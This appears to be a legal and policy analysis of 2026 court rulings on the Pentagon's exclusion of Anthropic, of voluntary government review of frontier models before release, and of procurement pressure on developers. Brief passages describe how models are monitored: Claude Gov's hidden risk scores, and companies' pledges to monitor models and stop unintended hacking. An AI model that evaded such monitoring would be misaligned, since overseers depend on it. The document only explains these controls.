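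**The § 3252 designation.** Lin read § 3252 as covering covert acts and hacking, not an open disagreement over contract terms. In her view, a supplier does not become an adversary by being stubborn or asking difficult questions. She did not rule out that an American company could be an adversary, but she found that the government had shown no "articulable basis" to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage.

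The Pentagon had also skipped steps that Congress required. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measures were available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered them, and he did not discuss them in his six identical letters to congressional committees. The department's rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. His memo was ready one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, which reinforced Lin's view that the stated reasons were a pretext.

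The best objection to this part of the ruling is that a supplier can endanger a military operation without meaning to sabotage it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who also filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, is right that commanders need to know whether a tool will work. Michael claimed, for instance, that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call the company in real time for permission to depart from its limits. Such uncertainty is a reason to choose another supplier, which Lin left the Pentagon free to do, but it does not make Anthropic an adversary under § 3252.

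**The ban on commercial ties.** The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. It argued that the court should not take his social media post literally, since he could not have meant to exceed his powers. Lin disagreed because Hegseth had used unqualified language, made the ban effective immediately and never withdrawn it. She added that the Pentagon could enforce the ban quietly by giving future contracts to other companies. Under *Lukens*, the 1940 case on the government's freedom as a buyer, it has wide discretion over which companies it buys from.

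Anthropic also challenged the other agencies that had carried out Trump's directive, citing § 558 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which bars unauthorized sanctions and orders. The agencies answered that they were choosing among optional AI models, which they called "internal IT housekeeping."

That would be a good answer if an agency had switched to a better chatbot, but the Treasury and others had said they were cutting ties because of Trump's directive, and Anthropic could no longer seek their business. Lin held that orders carrying out an unconstitutional directive were not authorized by law. She ruled against the Pentagon and eight other agencies, including the Treasury, State, Homeland Security and Energy departments and the GSA. The ruling gives suppliers a way to challenge agencies that follow a presidential instruction, but only if they can prove the instruction was unlawful.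 If a higher court rejected Lin's constitutional findings, it would probably reverse her § 558 ruling too.

Lin set aside the § 3252 designation and Hegseth's directive. She decided that Anthropic should also get a permanent injunction, because setting them aside would not stop agencies from following Trump's directive again. She refused a seven-day pause, noting that the government had complied with her preliminary injunction for more than five months without identifying any harm. But she left officials free to end their contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

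### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic had less success in the D.C. Circuit, which on April 8 refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict. Lin's March injunction was already in force, so other agencies could keep using Claude. MeriTalk reported that defense contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could still use it elsewhere.

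On September 25, the court upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Katsas, who had also written the court's opinion in the *Changji Esquel* export case, was joined by Judge Neomi Rao. He held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk covered by § 4713, whether the department or its contractors used it. He gave three reasons:

- Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop it from doing certain things.
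- Those restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked.
- A dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas, which left the Pentagon uncertain whether the model would work as needed.

Under § 4713, an agency can act against the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation to "deny" its use. If "manipulate" means only to shape or control, a developer manipulates a model's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. A refusal at the wrong moment could then deny the military use of the product, even if the developer meant no harm. Anthropic complains that the majority's rule applies "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive".

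Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects to the majority's reliance on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and thinks Congress had different threats in mind. The text of § 4713 gives the objection some support. Congress listed sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data before "otherwise manipulate", and judges often read a general term in light of the specific examples that come before it. On that reading, "manipulate" would cover other hostile interference but not every design choice a customer dislikes.

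The government can make a serious argument that Congress wrote "any person" where it had earlier written "an adversary", and that judges should not restore the requirement of a hostile motive. But nearly every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's first reason could apply to all of them. In California the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so it needed evidence specific to Anthropic. Its strongest was the dispute over how the military could use Claude.

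At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth's judgment about the risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", and Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable. In September the majority treated weighing a new technology's risks as Hegseth's responsibility. Lin also accepted that courts owe officials deference on national security, but required some evidence connecting Anthropic to the danger.

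Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company. But he found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a large contract. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026, and acted only after he refused the "all lawful uses" term.

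Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults. He wrote that such rhetoric seldom helps a court decide whether an executive action is lawful, and that most of the post was about the refusal anyway. He concluded that the "nub of this dispute was contractual".

**Due process.** The majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then given the company a fair chance to contest it. Section 4713 lets an agency postpone notice in an urgent case, so the government had clearer statutory support than under § 3252.

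Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that § 4713 did not authorize the action against Anthropic, so she did not need to decide the free speech claim, as Reason notes. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority's decision creates more uncertainty for contractors.

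### Where the rulings conflict

The wording of the two statutes explains much of the disagreement about supply chain risk. A judge could accept that Anthropic was not an "adversary" trying to "subvert" a military system and still hold that the company was a "person" who might "manipulate" one. The government also had to defend much broader measures in California. Excluding Claude from Pentagon systems is a plausible response to a dispute about how the Pentagon may use it, but stopping a contractor from using Claude in work for its private customers does nothing to resolve that dispute and looks more like punishment.

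The courts also assigned the burden of proof differently. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. In California, once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial reason, the government had to prove that it would have excluded the company anyway. This matters when officials have mixed motives, as they probably did here. Hegseth's ultimatum is strong evidence that refusing the term mattered, because he said what would happen if Anthropic refused. Michael's memo is equally direct evidence that the company's statements to the press also mattered.

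But the statutes and the burden of proof do not explain everything. Hegseth made both designations on March 3, after the same negotiations. Lin found that he used one to retaliate for speech, and the D.C. Circuit found that speech had not caused the other. They also interpreted the same evidence differently:

| Evidence | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon kept negotiating after Anthropic spoke out | Officials wanted a deal after punishing the company publicly | Anthropic's advocacy did not cause the exclusion |
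| Claude had refused government requests | The Centers for Disease Control had used the ordinary commercial model, and nobody suspected malice | Anthropic's restrictions could stop the model from working as needed |
| The overseas operation | An executive questioned the use, but Amodei confirmed that the company did not object | The dispute left the Pentagon unsure of Claude |

On free speech, Lin has the better explanation for the bar on commercial ties and the government-wide ban, both of which went far beyond any contract problem. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own systems is a closer case. Amodei's essay and the continued talks suggest that officials could tolerate criticism, but the government undermined its own account in California by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. Lin reasoned that, on this argument, accepting the Pentagon's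 term would not have protected the company, so its refusal cannot be the whole explanation.

The conflict over due process may be easier to resolve. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit had held in *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense* that officials must notify a company before labeling it a Chinese military company, unless they show a particular need for urgency. Lin relied on *Hesai* nine days later. The Anthropic majority could treat § 4713 differently because Congress had expressly allowed delayed notice in urgent cases. But it is still questionable whether the Pentagon had an emergency, since it planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

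The Pentagon can comply with both rulings. It can exclude Claude from its own contracts and subcontracts under § 4713, but it cannot rely on the § 3252 designation or carry out the other measures that Lin blocked. Before another agency could exclude Claude under § 4713, its head would have to make separate findings for that agency.

Neither court allowed the Pentagon to control what its contractors buy for unrelated work. The D.C. Circuit upheld only an exclusion from the department's own supply chain, and the government did not defend anything broader in California. Neither court required the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's limits. Neither allowed officials to exclude a supplier for its opinions, and Katsas found that officials had not excluded Anthropic for that reason.

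### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc, meaning before all its active judges. The company argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said the ruling conflicts with Lin's and with earlier decisions of the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic's main warning, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, is that companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

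Full appeals courts rarely rehear cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full D.C. Circuit would probably rehear this one, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favored the executive. If Anthropic won only on the issue of notice, the Pentagon might still be able to exclude it again after hearing its objections. A ruling that § 4713 requires hostile intent would help Anthropic much more, because the Pentagon would then need evidence of a threat, not just a disagreement over terms.

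The government had also appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit in April. Both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling, so it had not reviewed her reasoning when she made her final decision in August.

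## Voluntary review before release and pressure to take part

Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because officials had excluded it through formal decisions. A developer that delays a model at an official's request has much less to challenge in court, and the administration has relied heavily on such requests. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements with the center's predecessor in 2024. In June, Executive Order 14409 directed officials to design a more general review.

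### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models, and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable ones. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. Because the process measures only hacking abilities, the NSA director would have no clear basis for designating a model whose only danger was that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

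Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the designation. It can also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure. A utility, for example, could use it to find and fix flaws in its software before criminals had the same tool.

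The 30 days come before the partners get access, not before the public launch, and Trump set no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves. He also did not require approval at the end of either stage. A developer could lawfully skip the review, or launch on the thirty-first day if it heard nothing. But it could not sue officials for taking longer than 30 days, because section 5 rules out any right a company could enforce against the government.

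### What the sentence on licensing does

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in "this section" authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models.

The disclaimer limits how officials may read section 3, so the NSA director could not designate a model as covered and then cite the designation as authority to forbid its release. Trump probably could not have granted that authority anyway without a supporting statute.

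The disclaimer does not prohibit licensing under other laws. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing statutory powers, so the Commerce Department did not violate the order when it restricted Anthropic's models under export law ten days later. The disclaimer also does not prevent an agency from making review a condition of purchase. A president can revoke an executive order at any time.

The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order "voluntary in form" but thought it built "significant institutional architecture". That architecture could affect a developer even though it has no legal duty to use it, because officials who have tested a model for 30 days know what it can do and roughly when it will launch. This gives them time to block its release under another law.

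An earlier draft, from May, would have given them longer, up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House canceled a planned signing that month, and Trump signed the final version without ceremony, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The Next Web describes the 90-day testing as mandatory. But BGR found only two notable differences between the draft and the final order, the shorter period and a new consulting role for the Commerce Secretary. A switch from mandatory to voluntary review would have been more important than either, so review was probably voluntary in the draft too.

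### The launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had a new model, GPT-5.6, ready before the framework existed. In late June, the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked the company to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

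OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. On June 26 it began a limited preview instead and announced that the government had requested this. Quartz (2026) reported that about 20 partners got access, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, the company criticized the arrangement, writing that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and others. Altman told employees that agreeing was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, according to The Information.

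By July 7 the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch, Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. That day, Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the preceding weeks, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

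Officials did more in this case than the June order describes. The order lets a developer and the government choose early partners together. OpenAI also waited for the government to decide when the public could have the model, a step that isn't in the order.

### The unpublished framework

On August 4 officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to it. The administration did not publish it, so outsiders know its contents only from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

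By their account, a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that there was no clear definition of either "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. This version is broader than the June order in that a national security risk need not involve hacking, but narrower in that it leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. The omission is odd for a security review, since nobody can recall published weights. The framework also does not cover the Chinese open models that, as Nolan notes, worry Washington most.

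Taking part could disrupt a developer's work and delay its launch. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Nolan reads this limit as covering the developer's own staff. If so, a company that uses its newest model to write code or run experiments would lose some of that help while the government tested it. Officials also asked for models as close to launch as possible, so a company that learned of a problem late in the review might have to postpone a planned launch. Various officials will conduct the review, with no single agency in charge, so a developer could find it hard to learn who can confirm that the review is over.

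The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On September 9, 28 organizations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but argued that sharing it only with the largest companies puts smaller developers at a disadvantage and leaves Congress to write AI laws without seeing the administration's rules. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

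### Whether the White House Accord binds the companies

The Accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29 concerns how the companies supervise themselves. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities during training and after release, and to prevent them from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent outside auditor would each check that these controls worked, and a board committee would oversee everyone involved. The Accord does not provide for government testing or approval, so it would not be a release license even if a court could enforce it.

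A court almost certainly could not enforce the Accord. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The text in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) contains no penalty and gives no official the power to inspect a company. It also contains no promise by the government in return, which a contract would normally need. The signers wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

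On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force added dates to the pledges. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The pledges are still voluntary, and they set a deadline for hiring the auditors but none for finishing the audits, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

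Other laws could apply if a company lied about its compliance. The Federal Trade Commission could treat a false claim about a safety audit as a deceptive practice, and shareholders could sue if the claim misled them. But the offense would be the false statement, so a company that openly withdrew from the Accord would break no law.

A company might still hesitate, because the officials who run the task force have power over it in other ways. One vice chair, Emil Michael, negotiated for the Pentagon in the dispute with Anthropic. The task force also has 120 days from October 15, when it adopted its charter, to consider how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The companies are therefore making promises to people who may soon recommend rules for them.

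### The case for calling it de facto licensing

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, makes the most detailed argument that the review is voluntary "in name only". Conner concedes that no single step amounts to a licensing regime. But he argues that officials now act as a licensing agency does, because they set the standards a model must meet and decide who gets it early and when the public may have it. He sees the export controls on Anthropic as an "implicit threat" to every other developer. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after officials had forced Anthropic, its main rival, to withdraw two models.

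Critics on the right use the same label as Conner, who works for a left-leaning think tank. Nolan reported that Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Thierer expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration did.

Conner is especially worried about favoritism. With no public rules, he writes, officials could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. He does not claim that either has happened. An ordinary licensing agency could also play favorites, but it would usually have to publish its criteria and give a rejected applicant reasons that a court could review.

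### The case against

The simplest objection is that a developer can decline review. Neither the June order nor the reported framework contains a penalty for launching without it, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Under a real license requirement, OpenAI would have broken the law by opening GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26.

Companies also have their own reasons to take part. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected partners in April, two months before the June order, because it was worried about how hackers could use the model. Government testers have access to classified information about foreign hackers that companies lack, and a developer whose model caused a disaster would want to have had it tested first. Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" models, which suggests that companies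 may see review as a commercial advantage as well as a burden.

The security concern is also real, because a model that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and defenders need time to install fixes. Even Conner accepts that the government may sometimes have to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

These points explain why a company might agree to testing, but they do not fully explain the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI said publicly that it would have preferred open access and described its agreement as the quickest way to reach that goal. That reasoning makes sense only if OpenAI expected refusal to cause a longer delay or some other trouble. Kessler, who runs export controls, encouraged that expectation in July with his remark to Congress about his bureau's "tools".

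"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of how GPT-5.6 reached the public. It is less clear that the term fits the whole system, which excludes open models and, based on what sources told Axios, probably many developers of less advanced models. The best evidence would come from a developer declining the review and launching on schedule. If officials did nothing in response, Conner's argument would be much weaker.

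### When a request becomes unlawful coercion

Officials may ask a company to do something and argue for it as forcefully as they like, but the First Amendment bars them from using threats to suppress speech they could not lawfully ban.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island commission's notices to book distributors were an unlawful prior restraint, even though the commission could not ban a book or punish anyone. The notices listed publications that the commission considered unsuitable for young people. They thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that the commission could recommend prosecutions and that the police had the lists. A police officer visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the listed books. The distributor stopped selling them, and four publishers sued. The state argued that he had been free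 to ignore the notices, but the Court held that people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance companies in New York. The NRA, a gun rights group, alleged that she had offered to overlook an insurer's violations of insurance law if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA could pursue its claim. A plaintiff has to show that an official's conduct, seen in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Vullo could not use her power to enforce insurance law as leverage against the NRA's advocacy.

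Lower courts have often considered four factors, which the justices treated as useful guides and not as a checklist. The public evidence on GPT-5.6 points both ways on each:

| Factor | Signs of a threat | Signs of a request |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Officials approved access "customer by customer" | Altman described the talks as collaborative |
| Power over the company | Lutnick, who took part in the talks, can impose export controls | The two White House offices that made the request cannot |
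| How the company understood it | Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and agreed in order to speed up the full one | OpenAI called its participation voluntary |
| Mention of consequences | Anthropic had just lost two models to an export order | No official is known to have threatened OpenAI |

The timing is the best evidence of coercion. After June 12, an official did not have to mention export controls for OpenAI to think of them, and under *Bantam Books*, a threat can be implicit. But an official who believes that the law allows him to restrict a dangerous model can fairly warn its developer. In *Bantam Books*, the Court did not rule out officials privately advising a distributor on how to comply with the law. Whether a warning about export controls would count as such advice depends partly on whether export law covers hosted models, which no court has decided.

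OpenAI would have more trouble showing that the officials were trying to suppress speech. It would first have to persuade a judge that releasing a model is speech. Then it would have to deal with the stated reason for the request, which was to test the model's security. In *Bantam Books* the commission disapproved of the books' content, and in *Vullo* the alleged target was a political view. Nothing suggests that officials objected to opinions in GPT-5.6's answers.

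On the public evidence, a court would probably not find the request unlawful. A private message that tied the launch to export controls would help OpenAI show coercion, but not that the release was speech. If officials had made approval depend on how the model answered political questions, OpenAI would have a strong case on both.

### Who could sue

OpenAI is the most obvious plaintiff, but it has little reason to sue officials whose cooperation it will want for its next model. It would also have to show that it still needs a court's help, because the restriction on GPT-5.6 ended in July. It could argue that officials are likely to make the same demand again, and the framework makes that argument more plausible. Damages are unlikely, because the Supreme Court refused in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) to let people sue federal officials for them over First Amendment retaliation. Even Vullo, a state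 official, won immunity from the NRA's claim for damages when her case returned to the appeals court.

A claim under the Administrative Procedure Act would face a different obstacle, because a request that a developer may lawfully refuse is probably not a final agency action. If the developer refused and officials retaliated with a formal order, its case would be stronger because it could challenge that order and, as Anthropic did in California, use the officials' own statements to prove their motive.

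Customers who had to wait for GPT-5.6 could try to sue as well. *Bantam Books* helps them a little, because the publishers won even though the commission had pressured only distributors. *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) hurts their case more. Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue, largely because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and the plaintiffs had not shown that officials were likely to harm them in the future. OpenAI's customers could more easily prove who caused the delay, since the company announced that it had acted at the government's request. They would still need evidence that officials were likely to delay another model they planned to use.

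Smaller developers that were not invited to the August meeting cannot demand a place in the review, because the June order gives them no enforceable rights. But anyone, including them, could request the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sue an agency that refused to release it. The agency could withhold classified passages and trade secrets, but it would have to justify each omission to a judge. The plaintiff would not have to prove that anyone had been coerced.

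## Whether purchase terms govern commercial models too

A developer that wants federal contracts has a reason to accept government testing even without a threat from any official. In the June order, Trump disclaimed any mandatory license for releasing models, but Tillipman argues that federal buyers can impose a similar mandate through their purchase terms. She thinks the disclaimer "can be sincere because procurement, not a licensing mandate, supplies the compulsion".

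Her argument has four premises. Frontier developers want federal business. Contractors pass the government's terms on to the developers whose models they use. Building one product that meets the terms costs less than maintaining two. Agencies that cannot judge a model themselves will rely on a central assessment. If all four are true, developers will put their commercial models through the review without any law requiring it.

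Tillipman sees three ways this could happen. Congress could pass a purchasing statute, the White House could turn the review into acquisition policy, or a single agency could reward participation when it scores bids, as early as its next solicitation.

### Why agencies might rely on one assessment

Few purchasing offices can measure a frontier model's hacking abilities, because they lack the experts, test environments and classified threat information. Tillipman adds that no agency wants to be responsible for choosing the model that later causes a major cyber incident, and an official who chose a model from the government's own review can cite that review to defend the choice. In March the GSA signed an agreement for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to support evaluations on USAi, the platform where agencies test and adopt AI. In the June order, Trump also told the federal cybersecurity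 agency to help state and local authorities and infrastructure operators get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

The review works poorly as a credential, though. The National Security Agency's director designates a model as "covered" when it is capable enough to need special handling, which Tillipman calls a risk label, not a seal of approval. A developer can advertise that it took part, but a hospital or bank cannot check what the testers found, because the benchmark is classified and officials reportedly told the center in June to stop publishing its assessments. Agencies also do some of the testing themselves. The Energy Department requires its own bias tests, and the GSA's clause lets each agency run whatever tests it chooses. Agencies are likely to rely on a central assessment for hacking, where the necessary information is secret, but are less likely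 to do so for accuracy or political neutrality.

### Three earlier purchasing standards

Tillipman's best precedent is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document that their products met the standard, and other public bodies and private companies then began asking for the same documents. Vendors found it cheaper to make their ordinary products accessible than to keep a separate federal line, so the purchasing rule also changed the products sold to everyone else.

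Accessibility requirements for government purchases were unusually easy to extend to commercial products. Making a menu work with a screen reader is mostly a one-time task, and it doesn't make the program less attractive to other customers. But a 30-day wait before each launch burdens the developer every time and delays the product for private customers.

FedRAMP, the security review for cloud services, has had more mixed commercial effects. Amazon and Microsoft put some of their commercial services through the review, but they also built separate government clouds for agencies with stricter needs. A retailer that rents servers from either company does not have to use its government cloud.

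The third precedent is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the Pentagon created for its contractors. Tillipman traces it to a 2010 executive order on sensitive but unclassified information. Contractors objected, narrowing the certification and slowing its introduction for years. It applies to the computer systems that contractors use to handle government information, so a company can often confine the work to a closed-off part of its network. That protects the Pentagon's data but gives the company little reason to change what it sells to anyone else.

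CMMC and FedRAMP both started as executive policy and became requirements, and Tillipman adds that such frameworks outlast the administrations that create them. But of the three, only Section 508 clearly shows a purchasing standard coming to govern the commercial product too.

### When a developer complies, splits its products or leaves

A developer facing a purchase term can apply it to every product, sell the government a separate version, or give up federal sales. The best choice depends on the profit at stake, the cost of a separate version and the cost of applying the term everywhere.

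The figures in this example are invented. A developer earns $100 million a year in profit from federal sales and could maintain a government version for $40 million. It releases two new models a year, and each one adds $5 million a day to its profit from private customers. Holding both back for 30 days would cost 2 × 30 × $5 million, or $300 million a year.

| Purchase term | Profit at stake | Cost of a separate version | Cost of applying it everywhere | Best choice | Profit kept |
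|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias tests and a written report | $100m | $40m | $10m | Comply everywhere | $90m |
| 30-day hold on the version the government buys | $100m | $40m | $300m | Split | $60m |
| The same hold, but the government version may not share weights with a public model | $100m | $150m | $300m | Leave | $0 |
| 30-day hold on every model the developer makes | $100m | Not allowed | $300m | Leave | $0 |
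| The same, and contractors must drop any developer that refuses | $500m | Not allowed | $300m | Comply everywhere | $200m |

The bias tests affect commercial models the same way accessibility requirements did. Testing every model costs less than maintaining a separate government product, so private customers also get a tested model. With the 30-day hold, the developer is better off paying for a government version and launching its commercial models on time. If the agency doesn't allow that version to share weights with the commercial models, the developer has to train a second model for $150 million, which is more than the federal business is worth.

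The last row adds an assumed $400 million of profit from sales to federal contractors for their private work. The developer now risks $500 million by refusing, so it accepts a delay it would have rejected if only its federal sales were at stake. That rule would come closest to a release license. It would also be among the hardest to defend in court because, like the ban in *Gould*, it covers more than the work the government is paying for.

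Private demand can also change the result. If banks preferred models that had been through government testing, and their extra business added $270 million in profit, the 30-day hold would cost the developer only $30 million overall, so it would comply everywhere even in the second row. A smaller developer that earns $20 million from federal sales will not spend $40 million on a second version, so it must either accept the term for all its products or stop selling to the government.

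### Claude Gov as a second product

Anthropic was already selling the government a separate version of Claude before its dispute with the Pentagon. When it announced its Pentagon agreement in 2025, it listed Claude Gov models separately from Claude for Enterprise, its product for organizations.

Claude Gov and the commercial Claude had different safeguards, according to the undisputed evidence before the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic could detect harmful activity on the commercial Claude as it happened and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only recorded a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic could not see, and the monitoring could not affect the model's behavior. Claude Gov's usage policy was also looser. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and Anthropic did not have to extend either change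 to the public.

This is good evidence against the premise that one product line is always cheaper. Once a developer maintains a government version, it can often meet a new term by changing only that version. The evidence is weaker for terms about what a model can do. Anthropic can loosen a filter for one customer fairly easily, but removing hacking knowledge from the model itself might mean training another one. Some agencies also prefer the commercial product, as the Centers for Disease Control did in 2025, and a term in their contracts would apply to the version everyone else uses.

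### Anthropic's sales after its exclusion

Tillipman writes that contractors "rarely walk away from the customer" and fight over the terms instead. OpenAI did as she would expect and promised, within days of the June order, to give the government early access to its covered models. But she gives other reasons for such promises: the companies hoped to help write the framework, and cooperating with a voluntary system is a good argument against a mandatory one.

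Anthropic did refuse a term, and it could probably afford to because the public sector accounted for little of its revenue. Its canceled Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, while the company was reportedly on track for at least $18 billion in revenue in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that in March court declarations, the company's executives expected more than half a billion dollars of annual recurring revenue from the public sector that year. That was about 3 percent of the $18 billion.

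Sales then grew much faster than expected. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $19 billion a year in early March, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026). In an amended securities filing, the company reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter alone, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It also reported a quarterly operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing power. Revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion, according to figures that Sacra, an investment research firm, took from the filing. Half a billion dollars from the public sector would be less than 2 percent of that nine-month total.

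Anthropic went public in November while still shut out of Pentagon contracts, as Sacra notes. Its sales and public offering show that a frontier developer can thrive after losing the Pentagon as a customer, but not that it could survive losing every customer that works for the Pentagon. Lin suspended the government-wide ban and the bar on commercial ties on March 26, less than a month after officials announced them. Enforcing that bar would have been "a death blow" to the business, according to an expert in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*.

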